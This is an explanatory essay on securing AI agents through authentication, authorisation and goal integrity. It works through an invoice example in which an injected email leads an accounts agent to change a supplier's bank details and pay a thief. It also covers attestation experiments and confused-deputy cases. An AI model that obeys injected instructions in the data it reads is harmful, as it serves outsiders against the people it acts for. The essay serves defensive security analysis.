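# Authentication, authorisation and goal integrity in the security of AI agents

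## Agents, principals and the security terms the subject needs

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read data and take actions as well as answer questions. An office agent may read its user's mail, change records in a company database or send money. The systems it uses need to check it, and most of the checks now in use come from older computer security. Authentication means checking that a party is who or what it claims to be. Authorisation means deciding whether a party may perform a given action on a given resource. Goal integrity is a newer term, and researchers dispute its exact definition. Roughly, an agent has goal integrity when it pursues the objective it has authority to pursue. An agent can prove its identity and hold valid permissions but still work for someone else, because text it has read or its training has changed its goal.

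### How an agent works

Suppose that Alice, who handles accounts at a company, asks an agent to pay this week's approved invoices. The agent cannot do this in one step. It has to find the invoices, open them, compare them with the supplier records and then order the payments, and what it does at each point depends on what it has found so far. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the choice of each action as

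$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

where $f$ is the language model and $p$ is the request that began the task. $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the trajectory, the record of every earlier action together with the result it produced. $M_t$ is the memory that the agent keeps from one task to the next, which holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's preferences and summaries of past conversations. The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples its action from a probability distribution, so the same inputs can lead to different actions on different runs.

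The action is usually a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Software around the model executes the call. The outside system changes state and returns an observation, such as the contents of an email or a confirmation of payment. The software adds the action and the observation to the trajectory, and the model chooses its next action. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or reaches a limit. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same cycle, in which the agent may fetch new material for the model many times before it responds.

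In the formula, the action depends on several inputs, and Alice's request is only one of them. After twenty steps, the request may be a small part of the text the model is working from.

### One stream for instructions and data

In practice these inputs reach the model as a single text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how a chat template joins the system message, the user's request and the tool results into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Special markers show where each message begins and what kind of message it is. Only these markers separate Alice's request from the body of a stranger's email, because the model's architecture processes both with the same attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others. Developers have also trained these models to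 follow instructions in their input, which makes agents possible but also makes a model likely to follow an instruction whatever its source.

Database software once had a similar fault, which parameterised queries largely fixed. An attacker could type SQL, the language of database queries, into a web form and get the database to run it. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command and the user's values separately, so the database engine can never treat a value as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model has no equivalent way to separate the two, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. *Agent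 Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several US universities, among others, goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get round defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. Nobody has proved this, but the record so far supports it, since attackers have repeatedly beaten both explicit delimiters and detectors that look for instructions inside data.

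One form of training, the instruction hierarchy, teaches a model to give more weight to text marked as trusted. According to the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), such hierarchies reduce the risk but don't remove it, and researchers have evaluated them mostly on static models rather than deployed agents.

A prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow instructions that its principals, the parties it properly acts for, did not authorise. It is indirect when it arrives in data that the agent reads.

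An agent that ignored every instruction outside the user's request would fail at much of the work that people give it. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents robust to prompt injection, gives the example of a tool result that tells the agent to confirm an action by entering a code from the inbox. The instruction comes from outside the agent's trust boundary, but the agent has to follow it to finish the job. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, consider an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. Whether the request is legitimate depends on whether the approval is real, which the agent cannot determine from the wording of the email.

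Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested the point on 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair were identical except for one clause, which in one version claimed some prior authority for the assistant to act and in the other did not. Two of Meta's injection detectors, which were given only the emails, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a measure where 0.5 is chance. The test is somewhat hard on the detectors, because neither version contained the override phrases that they look for. But a detector given only the email could not have fully determined the right response anyway, since that also depended on whether the user had asked for a summary of the mail or for replies to it. An accounts agent faces the same problem with every invoice, because each one is a request for money from an outsider.

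### Principals, credentials and delegation

Much of the security vocabulary dates from the shared computers of the 1970s. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and "thus the unit of accountability". A principal can be a person, an organisation or a program, as long as the system can attribute requests to it. Alice is a principal, and her agent can be another if the company gives it its own identity. If the agent logs in as Alice, the records will attribute its actions to her.

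A credential is data, such as a certificate or token, that a party presents to prove its identity or its permissions. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets NIST's current terms for proving identity. NIST's *Glossary* to the guidelines defines authentication as the process by which a claimant proves possession and control of something tied to an account, such as a cryptographic key. A public-key certificate, signed by a certificate authority, links an identifier to a public key, and the holder proves the link by using the matching private key. Permissions are more often carried in an access token, which is unrelated to the tokens of text that a model reads. The system that issues the access token records what its holder may do, and the system that receives it applies those limits.

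Authorisation is the decision to grant access. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline where a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings but only a boarding agent may print the passenger list for a flight. They use the word in a wider sense in their list of security violations, which covers the release of information, its modification and the denial of its use. There, an "unauthorized" act is one that goes against the wishes of whoever controls the information, and it may also break the rules the system is meant to enforce. An action that the rules permit can therefore still be unauthorised in the wider sense, if the person who controls the information does not want it. Saltzer and Schroeder say the biggest complication is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

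Delegation is one principal giving another the authority to act for it, usually within limits. The nearest term in the 1975 glossary is propagation, in which a principal with access to an object authorises another principal in turn. Alice's company delegates when it lets the agent make payments on its behalf. Deciding how much to delegate is harder for an agent than for ordinary software. The principle of least privilege requires every program to run with only the privileges its job needs. The developer of a phone app can list those in advance because the app performs a fixed set of tasks, whereas an agent's tasks change with each request. Booth and colleagues treat this as an open question and ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment. A company that wants its accounts agent to handle whatever comes up will tend to let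 it edit supplier records every week, even when no supplier has changed banks.

NIST defines *data integrity* as the property that data have when nobody has altered them in an unauthorised manner. A system has *system integrity* when it "performs its intended function in an unimpaired manner, free from unauthorized manipulation". An email that reaches Alice's company exactly as a thief wrote it has data integrity. It is less clear whether an agent that obeys the email still has system integrity, because its code and its weights (the numbers that training produced) are unchanged, but it has stopped performing its intended function. The term for the property that this agent lacks is *goal integrity*.

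### The reference monitor

The agent itself is poorly suited to carrying out the checks, since text that changes its actions could change its checking too. The classical solution is a reference monitor, a trusted component outside the program that checks every access the program attempts. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the idea for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Barriers around the machine could not stop a malicious user who had legitimate access to it, so Anderson's panel proposed controlling each reference that a running program makes to data, devices or other programs. The monitor looks up the reference in an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object and the permitted kinds of access in the cells. In Alice's company, the accounts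 agent's row would allow it to read the mailbox, edit the supplier records and make payments up to a limit. A stranger's row would only allow them to deliver mail.

Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. The operating system GCOS III failed all three requirements. It suspended its memory checks while most of its supervisor program ran on a user's behalf. With the supervisor counted as part of the monitor, the monitor was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too many to verify. Testers had also broken into GCOS III several times. The requirement that every access pass through the check is now called complete mediation, a term from Saltzer and Schroeder, and NIST still cites the 1972 report in its definition of the *general reference monitor concept*.

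*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the design to agents. It treats the model as an untrusted component, however well trained. The monitor sits at the action boundary, the set of interfaces through which the agent reads files, runs commands, uses the network or updates stored data. It permits or rejects each request according to a policy. If a hijacked model proposes a forbidden action and the monitor blocks it before execution, no security violation has occurred. The monitor, the policy and the operating system beneath them belong to the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

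The guarantee also depends on conditions the monitor cannot ensure. Anderson assumed positive identification of all users at all times. The 2026 paper adds a condition that matters more for agents, which is that the policy must capture what the user intended. Enforcing the policy does not establish this, and how to verify it remains an open research problem.

### The invoice example

Alice's company has given its accounts agent a certificate, which identifies it, and an access token, which lets it read mail, edit supplier records and make payments of up to 5,000 euros. Alice asks the agent to pay this week's approved invoices. The agent opens the mailbox, where one email contains a thief's instructions to change a supplier's bank details and pay 4,800 euros.

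The email enters the trajectory as an observation, in the same stream as Alice's request. The model next issues a call to edit the supplier's record. The monitor lets the call through because the certificate is genuine and the token covers supplier records. The model then issues a call to pay 4,800 euros to the supplier, whose record now holds the thief's account number. The certificate is still genuine, the token covers payments and the amount is below the limit, so the monitor allows the payment and the money goes to the thief.

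The log shows the accounts agent making a permitted payment to a supplier on the company's books. Nobody stole a key, forged a token or altered the agent's software. The two actions are also ordinary. Suppliers do change banks, and the same two tool calls would have been correct if Alice had asked for them. Siu and colleagues make the general point that an identical action can be legitimate or a violation, depending on whose instruction led to it and what objective it serves.

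Cross-site request forgery is an older web attack that resembles this case. In NIST's description, a customer who is logged in to a bank clicks a malicious link in an email and unintentionally authorises a large transfer. The login is real, and the customer is entitled to move the money. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider leads into using its own authority on the outsider's behalf, and the accounts agent fits that definition.

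The theft raises three questions about the agent: who is acting, what it may do, and whose purpose it is serving. Booth and colleagues list half a dozen existing protocols and standards that a company could build on to answer the first two. They list none for the third, and instead ask readers how an agent might convey the intent of its actions.

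## What authenticating an agent proves

Standards for authenticating agents are further along than those for authorisation or goal integrity. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 standards, regulations, papers and industry reports in *AI Identity*, and judged authentication the most mature part of agent identity. Practice lags behind the standards, though. In an industry survey they cite, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as principals with their own identity, and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are fixed strings that a program sends with each request. Such a key doesn't prove who is using it because, as NIST's *Back to the Future* points out, any person or service that gets hold of it can call the API.

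### Four kinds of identity

"The agent's identity" can mean the identity of the model, the configured agent, the running process or the role someone has delegated to it. Otsuka and colleagues separate these meanings because people who confuse them choose the wrong tools.

| Kind | For Alice's accounts agent | Typical credential or record | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights | Hash of the weights, model card | Until retraining |
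| Configured agent | The system prompt and the set of tools | Agent card, hash of the system prompt | A session or task |
| Running process | The program now running on one server | SPIFFE certificate or token | Short, with automatic renewal |
| Delegated role | The authority to pay invoices for Alice | Access token | As long as the grant |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. The hash of a model's weights can't single out Alice's agent, because thousands of other companies may use the same weights. A model card, which describes a model's training data and intended use, is even weaker evidence of identity, because it is a voluntary disclosure with no cryptographic link to the running model. The configured agent is closer to what Alice means by "my agent", but the same configuration can run as thousands of processes at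 once. The delegated role is a different kind of thing, because a model, an agent or a process can each hold it, and the tokens that convey it belong to authorisation.

### How a process gets its identity

Most current proposals identify the running process. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running program or service. It was drafted for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most internet protocols, and an IETF working group has since adopted it and replaced it with its own version. The draft builds on SPIFFE, an open standard for naming workloads and giving them credentials. A SPIFFE ID consists of a trust domain, such as Alice's company, and a path within it, such as "accounts-agent".

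SPIRE is software that issues these identities. It has to decide whether the process asking for the name "accounts-agent" should get it, and it does so without a password. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* sets out the procedure, which for Alice's company would run as follows:

1. An administrator registers the name together with a list of selectors, the properties that a process must have to receive it. These can include the user account the process runs under, its file path and its service account in Kubernetes, a system that schedules programs across many machines.
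2. A small SPIRE program starts on each machine and proves which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud it presents an identity document that Amazon issued for that machine, and the central SPIRE server asks Amazon to confirm it.
3. The server gives the local program its own identity, followed by credentials for the workloads that may run on that machine.
4. The accounts agent starts and asks the local program for its identity. The local program asks the operating system which process is calling, and looks up that process's properties.
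5. If the properties match the selectors, the local program hands over the credential, called an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document).

An SVID can be a certificate or a token. The recipient must be able to check that it is, in the words of SPIFFE's *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone*, "proven as authentic" and "proven to belong to the presenter". For a certificate, the full proposition is that an authority in the company's trust domain gave this name to the holder of this key, after a process with the registered properties, running on a recognised machine, asked for it.

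All of those properties concern how the operating system runs the program, not the text the program is working on. The model may not even be on that machine, because in the draft by Kasselman and colleagues it is a separate service to which the agent sends its context. They also forbid giving the model any access to the agent's credentials, so that injected text cannot trick it into revealing them. That rule is sensible, but it means that the model chooses the requests and the surrounding program signs them, including a request to pay a thief.

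### Proof of possession, agent cards and hardware

Two programs with SPIFFE certificates can open a connection on which each proves its identity to the other by proving that it holds the private key for its certificate. Large systems often place a gateway between the programs. The gateway ends one connection and opens another, so the service behind it can't see the original caller. A token sent with the request can pass through the gateway and identify the caller, but according to SPIFFE, an attacker who obtains the token in transit can use it to impersonate the caller.

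Proof of possession reduces that risk. In one version, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the client generates a key pair, and the authorisation server ties the access token to the public key. The client signs a new proof for each request with the private key, and the receiving service checks both the token and the proof. A thief who finds the token in a log file can't use it without the private key. The IETF draft uses a similar proof token, which names the intended recipient, expires quickly and carries a hash of the identity token it accompanies.

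The proof shows the recipient that whoever made the request held the private key tied to the token and signed the proof for this request a short time ago. In some schemes the sender also signs a digest of the request's contents, which for a payment proves that nobody changed the amount or the account number on the way. But in the invoice theft, the request reached the payment system exactly as the agent sent it. The proof may not even identify a single running copy of the agent. SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* specification allows two instances of a program on one machine to receive tokens with the same identifier.

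Agent cards let agents from different organisations find each other. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, the card is a short file that an agent publishes at a standard place on its web server, giving its name, its skills and the authentication it requires. The publisher may sign the card. A valid signature proves that the holder of the publisher's key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the description in it is true. As Otsuka and colleagues note, no third party vouches for the model's origin or the agent's behaviour, so a dishonest operator can publish any card it likes.

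Hardware attestation gives the strongest evidence of which software is running. A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor that protects the code and data inside it from the operating system and even from the machine's owner. The hardware measures the code as it loads and signs the measurement, which a remote party can compare with the value it expects. A match shows that the expected code is running unmodified inside a genuine protected environment, provided the hardware maker can be trusted. It does not show that the code does what anyone wants.

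### Why the goal falls outside these checks

Suppose the accounts agent runs on two Fridays, and the thief's email is in the inbox on only one of them. The weights, system prompt, program, machine and keys are the same on both days. A check that depends only on those things gives the same result both times, so it can't distinguish the theft from an ordinary payment run. In the earlier notation for an agent's choice of action, the email enters through the trajectory $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$, while the credentials cover the model $f$, the program around it and at most the fixed part of the memory $M_t$. Longer keys or better hardware wouldn't help, because the problem doesn't depend on any weakness in the cryptography.

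In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem on the shared supercomputers that scientists use. An agent with permission to process a project's genomics data reads a file in which an attacker has hidden instructions. The agent still passes authentication because it holds its user's valid login tickets and file permissions. Li, Niu and colleagues call this agent the "hijacked authorized agent", and write that the defender's tools check "identity, but not intent". Otsuka and colleagues reach the same conclusion about protected hardware, which will still run an agent after a prompt injection because the agent's code hasn't changed since it was loaded. They call it a category error to assume that correct cryptography implies a correct purpose.

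Authentication is useful even though it isn't meant to prove that a person or an agent is honest. Knowing who a bank clerk is also gives some evidence about what the clerk will do that afternoon, because people's interests and habits rarely change within an hour. An agent's identity is much weaker evidence about its next action, because a single email can redirect the agent between one tool call and the next.

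### Binding identity more deeply

If the usual credentials cover too little, they can be made to cover more. Otsuka and colleagues describe a framework that hashes the model's parameters and software version into the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested what this kind of binding achieves. They simulated a federation of organisations whose agents handled student records, and ran fourteen kinds of attack on five language models, with five wordings and three repeats of each. They used a panel of judge models to determine whether each attack had failed. They added their defences one layer at a time. The attestation layer compared the running model, the code of one tool and a hash of the system prompt with approved values before the agent acted.

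| Attack | Stopped without attestation | Stopped with attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool | 81% | 100% |
| Someone edits the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Hidden instruction in data the agent reads | 52% | 52% |

The model swap shows the value of the method. The substitute model did its job normally, so only a comparison with the approved model could reveal the swap. Attestation made no difference to the hidden instruction, which the attacker had placed in an adviser's notes, because no layer compared the notes with anything. Any resistance came from the models themselves. Two never stopped the attack, and another stopped it 93% of the time. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026 (they included GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B), so the 52% figure is weak evidence about current agents. The finding that attestation made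 no difference is better evidence, because it follows from what the layer checks.

The layer's protection against the attacks it did stop is also limited, because in the released software the report of what is running comes from the calling agent's own host. An attacker who controls that host can send a false report. Nguyen and Husain suggest hardware attestation, which their prototype does not include. It would make the report harder to fake, but the report would still cover the same three items.

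A system could also authenticate the text itself. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents at run time, computes a hash for each prompt from its origin, content and metadata, and validates it before the model processes the prompt. This would catch an attacker who altered Alice's request after she sent it or tried to pass off a message as hers, but not the thief's email if the system correctly labelled it as mail from outside. The agent has to read outside mail to do its job, and an accurate label helps only if the model gives it the right weight.

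Hashing everything the agent has read wouldn't help either, because a hash is useful for checking only when someone has an approved value to compare it with. The company can approve a system prompt in advance, but it can't approve this week's mail before it arrives.

Authentication can also use signals from inside the model. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, before it produces each token. The SVIP method uses these to show that a particular model produced a particular output. It would catch a provider that charged for a large model and secretly ran a cheaper one. After an injection, though, the right model is still producing the output, and its hidden states are genuine. Otsuka and colleagues write that SVIP links hidden states to an identity without showing that the reasoning behind them is uncorrupted. A program that searched hidden states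 for signs of an injection would be detecting attacks rather than authenticating the model, and it would sometimes be wrong.

### Whether a changed agent is still the same agent

Agents also change without being attacked. Over a month, the accounts agent might add notes about suppliers to its memory, get a new system prompt from its developer and move to a fine-tuned model, one trained further on new examples. Whether it is still the same agent depends on the credential.

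An agent's SPIFFE ID would normally survive changes to its system prompt, model and memory. The agent would fail to get its credential only if the company had registered a property that changed, such as the fingerprint of a software package containing the system prompt. Kasselman and colleagues want the identifier to be stable because authorisation decisions and audit records depend on it. In Nguyen and Husain's system, the identifier is a hash of the agent's public key, so it also survives, but the attestation layer would reject the new prompt and model until the organisation approved them. That layer doesn't check memory. Under the framework that hashes the model into the identity document, fine-tuning produces a different agent, but rewriting the system prompt may not.

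These rules all depend on files or keys, which are a poor guide to behaviour. Fine-tuning that changes the weights slightly might leave the agent's behaviour much the same, but it would completely change the hash. One false line in memory about a supplier's bank account could misdirect payments for months without changing any of the hashes.

It is reasonable to keep an agent's name constant, so that its records stay connected, but to approve only a particular version. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes an identity token that includes the agent's model, provider and version. In the IETF draft, the issuer can reassess an agent's configuration every time it renews a short-lived credential. Both would help a service notice a new model. Changes to memory are harder to handle, because an agent that learns from its work is supposed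 to change its memory, and nobody has approved the new contents in advance.

Otsuka and colleagues would drop the idea of a credential that is either valid or revoked, and define identity as a continuing relationship between what an agent declares and what others observe it doing. A confidence score falls when the two diverge, but they give no rule for calculating it. The invoice theft would also be hard to detect this way, because both of the agent's actions were routine and little would lower the score until the money had gone.

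### Attribution and revocation after a hijack

Once the company discovers the theft, investigators can list every record the agent edited and every payment it made after the email arrived, provided the agent has its own identity. South warns that many systems can't do this today, because they log an agent's calls in the same way as its user's. A delegation token with separate fields for the user and the agent fixes that. The IETF draft requires each log entry to record at least the agent's identifier, the user it acts for, the resource, the action requested, the decision and the time, along with any risk assessment that influenced the decision.

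Identity also gives the company something to revoke. Without a revocation signal, a service may go on accepting a token until it expires. Under the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), a standard for sending such signals, services subscribe to events from the identity provider, which notifies them as soon as a credential or session should no longer be accepted. The payment system could then end the agent's session and discard its cached tokens within moments. SPIFFE has no equivalent of its own for its newer token format, as the *WIT-SVID* specification does not cover how revocations are distributed. South adds that if an agent is compromised, the organisation should delete its identity from every connected system as well as revoke its current credentials.

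Revocation starts only when somebody notices the compromise. An identity provider can detect a stolen key, which may be used in two places at once, but a hijacked agent keeps using its own key from its own machine. Otsuka and colleagues observe that identity infrastructure has no mechanism for detecting that someone else has taken control of an agent. Revocation also leaves the cause in place. If the company issues the agent a new certificate and connects it to the same mailbox, the thief's email will still be there.

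Cutting off the source of injected text can work better. In one of Nguyen and Husain's attacks, a compromised partner organisation served shared documents that contained a hidden instruction. When the receiving organisation revoked the partner and refused its messages, the share of attacks stopped rose from 37% to 93%, and most of the remainder were trials in which the judges returned no verdict. So authentication can defend against injected text when the text comes from a party whose identity can be revoked. Blocking the email address of the thief who wrote to Alice's company would be less effective, because the thief was a stranger who can get another address.

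### The payment Alice never wanted

Non-repudiation means that a party can't later deny an action it took. Banks and hospitals rely on it, and signed logs are the usual way to provide it. In Nguyen and Husain's log, each entry contains a hash of the one before and carries the organisation's signature, so a later edit breaks the chain. They acknowledge that nobody would detect the deletion of the most recent entries, and that someone with the signing key could construct a false history that passed every check.

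Suppose Alice's company has fixed both faults. Every field in the log entry for the stolen 4,800 euros is correct, and the entry proves that Alice's agent made the payment under authority she had delegated. It does not prove that she wanted the payment, though a reader could easily think so because people usually take a signature as a sign of consent. A signature on a cheque is evidence of consent because the signer had a chance to look at the cheque first. Alice had no such chance, because the program signed this payment without showing it to her.

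Asking Alice to confirm each payment may not restore the link. NIST's post warns that people who face too many requests learn to click "allow" without thinking, which undermines the accountability that the approval was meant to provide. Even a careful Alice might have approved this payment if the screen showed only the amount and the name of a supplier she knew. The log would then also include her approval, which would count against her.

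A better log makes it harder for Alice to dispute the payment from the log alone. Her defence depends on the thief's email and the order of the steps the agent took after reading it. The IETF draft does not require logs to include the text an agent has read, and Nguyen and Husain's log does not yet record even a hash of the prompt. Unless the company has kept the trajectory separately, the surviving evidence identifies Alice and her agent but not the thief.

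## What authorisation covers, and the confused deputy

The thief who took 4,800 euros from Alice's company needed no permissions of their own because her agent already had the necessary ones. Whether tighter permissions would have prevented the theft depends on how an agent gets permissions and how precisely anyone can define them in advance.

### How an agent gets permission

The quickest way for Alice to give her agent access is to tell it her password. According to NIST, people have quickly got used to giving agents their personal and company logins. The payment service then can't distinguish the agent from Alice, so it can't set a lower limit for the agent. The agent can do anything she can, and she can't withdraw its access without changing her password. An agent that operates her web browser has much the same power even if it never learns the password, because it acts inside a session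 she has opened. South warns that such agents bypass the authorisation controls on APIs, and that a service can hardly tell their actions from the user's.

OAuth, the web's usual system for giving one program limited access to an account held elsewhere, removes the need to share a password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the sequence for MCP, a widely used protocol that connects agents to outside tools and data. The agent's software first sends the payment service a request without a token. The service rejects it and returns the location of its authorisation server and the scopes the request needs. A scope is a label for a kind of access, such as "payments:write". The software opens Alice's browser at the authorisation server, where she logs in and approves the access. The server sends a one-time code back through the browser, and the software exchanges the code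 for an access token. The software must also send a secret it created at the start, so someone who intercepts the code can't redeem it. It then includes the token in every later request, and the agent never receives the password.

However, an access token need not name the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program can trade a token it holds for a new one, for either impersonation or delegation. An impersonation token names only Alice, while a delegation token names Alice as the subject, in the *sub* field, and the agent as the actor, in the *act* field. With a delegation token, the payment service can apply separate limits to Alice and the agent and log both. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, April 2026) notes that existing standards still had no consistent way to represent the subject and actor across different kinds of token,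 and drafts one.

### The theft inside every permission set

Alice can't delegate permissions that she lacks. The company may also allow the agent less than it allows her, and a payment run needs only some of what either of them may do. The agent's effective permission is whatever all three sets have in common:

$$E = P_{\text{Alice}} \cap P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{task}}$$

Suppose Alice is authorised to pay suppliers up to 20,000 euros at a time and the agent up to 5,000. The agent also works for the purchasing department, so it is allowed to read contracts that Alice is not.

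| Action | Alice | Agent | Payment run | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the accounts mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit a supplier's record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay a listed supplier 4,800 euros | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay a listed supplier 12,000 euros | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Read the payroll file | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read purchasing contracts | No | Yes | No | No |

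The intersection stops Alice from using the agent to read the purchasing contracts, and it stops any email from getting the agent to pay out 12,000 euros or open the payroll file. But both steps of the theft, the edit and the payment, are in the last column.

Delegation can narrow the permissions further. Suppose the accounts agent passes the payments to a second agent, which does nothing else. Under the rule of scope attenuation, each step of delegation may narrow the permissions it passes on but never widen them:

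$$S_2 \subseteq S_1 \subseteq S_0$$

Here $S_0$ is everything Alice may do, $S_1$ is the accounts agent's effective permission $E$, and $S_2$ covers only payments of up to 5,000 euros to listed suppliers. The payment agent's token might contain these fields:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "accounts-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "payments:write"
}
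```

The thief's email reaches only the accounts agent. That agent edits the supplier's record, which $S_1$ permits, and asks the payment agent to pay the supplier 4,800 euros, which $S_2$ permits. The payment agent has never seen the email and can only pay suppliers, but it still pays the thief because the record it relies on is false.

Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposes checks for such chains. The receiving service confirms that each step's scopes are a subset of the delegator's, that whoever receives authority at one step grants it at the next, and that the steps are in chronological order. The chain behind the stolen payment would pass all of these checks. A longer chain would pass too, since any action allowed at the last step is also allowed at every earlier one. A delegator can block an action only by leaving it out of the scopes it grants,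 and a payment run has to include supplier payments. Attenuation is still useful because it limits what an attacker can do with any one agent. If the thief's text had reached the payment agent instead, that agent could not have changed the bank details.

There are two main ways to narrow a token. The first is token exchange, in which the accounts agent asks the authorisation server for a narrower token to give to the payment agent. South notes that this keeps policy in one place and simplifies revocation, but adds a delay. The second is to use a token format such as Macaroons or Biscuits, which lets the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. If Alice then withdraws the accounts agent's access, there is no obvious way to extend the revocation down a chain of tokens that other agents may already have delegated again. South suggests limiting how many times each token can be used,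 to reduce the damage if revocation comes late.

The nested fields are also weaker evidence of who delegated to whom than they appear. Under the token exchange standard, the earlier actors in the chain are listed for information only. Unless each delegator signs its own step, a service has no cryptographic proof that the listed delegations happened. IETF's *Transaction Tokens* (2026), still a draft in July, addresses the related problem of keeping the user's identity, the workload's identity and the authorisation context unchanged as a request passes between services in a single trusted domain. In the theft, the payment service would have learned from such a token, correctly, that the request came from a payment run that Alice had started.

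### Hardy's compiler

The accounts agent is a confused deputy. The term comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, which Hardy described about eleven years later in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare had given the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory.

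The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. One user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler requested to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had its licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy found a problem with each obvious repair. The compiler could reject output files outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject any file in SYSX, but that directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access might want output there. It could reject BILL by name, but BILL was not the only sensitive file. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare added the licence. Meanwhile the operating system's rule for when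 a program could open a file had grown to include fourteen Boolean operators ("and"s and "or"s).

Hardy argued that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and could not specify which one to use for a given file. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between them. If the compiler opened the debugging file with the user's authority, an attempt to write to BILL would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and Tymshare had other kinds of permission besides file access. The fix did not obviously extend to either.

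His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would have a capability for STAT, and the user would pass it another for the output file. Knowing the name BILL would then be useless to a user who had no capability for the file. Hardy's company later built the KeyKOS operating system on this principle. He reported that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. He was writing as the architect of a commercial product, but his diagnosis does not depend on how well KeyKOS worked.

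The same fault also occurs in the software around agents, where keeping the sources of authority separate works well. *Security Best Practices*, from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), describes a proxy server that connects many agents to an outside service. The proxy uses the same identifier with the service whichever agent is calling. After Alice has approved the proxy once, the service leaves a cookie in her browser and no longer requests her consent. An attacker can register a program with the proxy and send Alice a link. When she clicks it, the service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the authorisation code goes to the attacker, who can now use the service as Alice. The proxy has used her approval of one program to benefit another. To prevent this, MCP requires such a proxy to record which programs each user has approved, and to get the user's approval for any new one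 before it contacts the service.

### What a capability can't settle for an agent

The compiler had two fixed jobs, so its programmers could decide in advance which capability each would use. Alice's agent has no fixed jobs. Her request doesn't mention any supplier, amount or account number, because the agent has to find them. The company therefore has to give the agent capabilities broad enough for whatever it might find, which means the mailbox, the supplier records and the bank account. When the thief's email names a supplier, the agent provides the authority to edit that supplier's record, which separates the naming and authority that Hardy wanted to keep together.

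A stricter design would accept a change to a supplier's record only from someone with a capability for that record. A supplier could use its capability to update its own bank details on the company's website, but the thief would have no capability and couldn't change them. That would stop the theft, but only by taking the decision away from the agent. If the agent is to keep handling these emails itself, another part of the system must record which sender supplied each value in its tool calls. The model keeps no reliable record of this, so information-flow designs are meant to track it outside the model.

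Even a perfect record would leave a second problem. The user at Tymshare had no right to write to BILL for any reason, so a rule about who may write to which file is enough to identify the violation. But Alice's agent has the right to edit supplier records. Its edit was wrong because the supplier had not changed banks. A capability limits what an agent can access but not why, so a capability for the supplier's record allows a false change as well as a true one.

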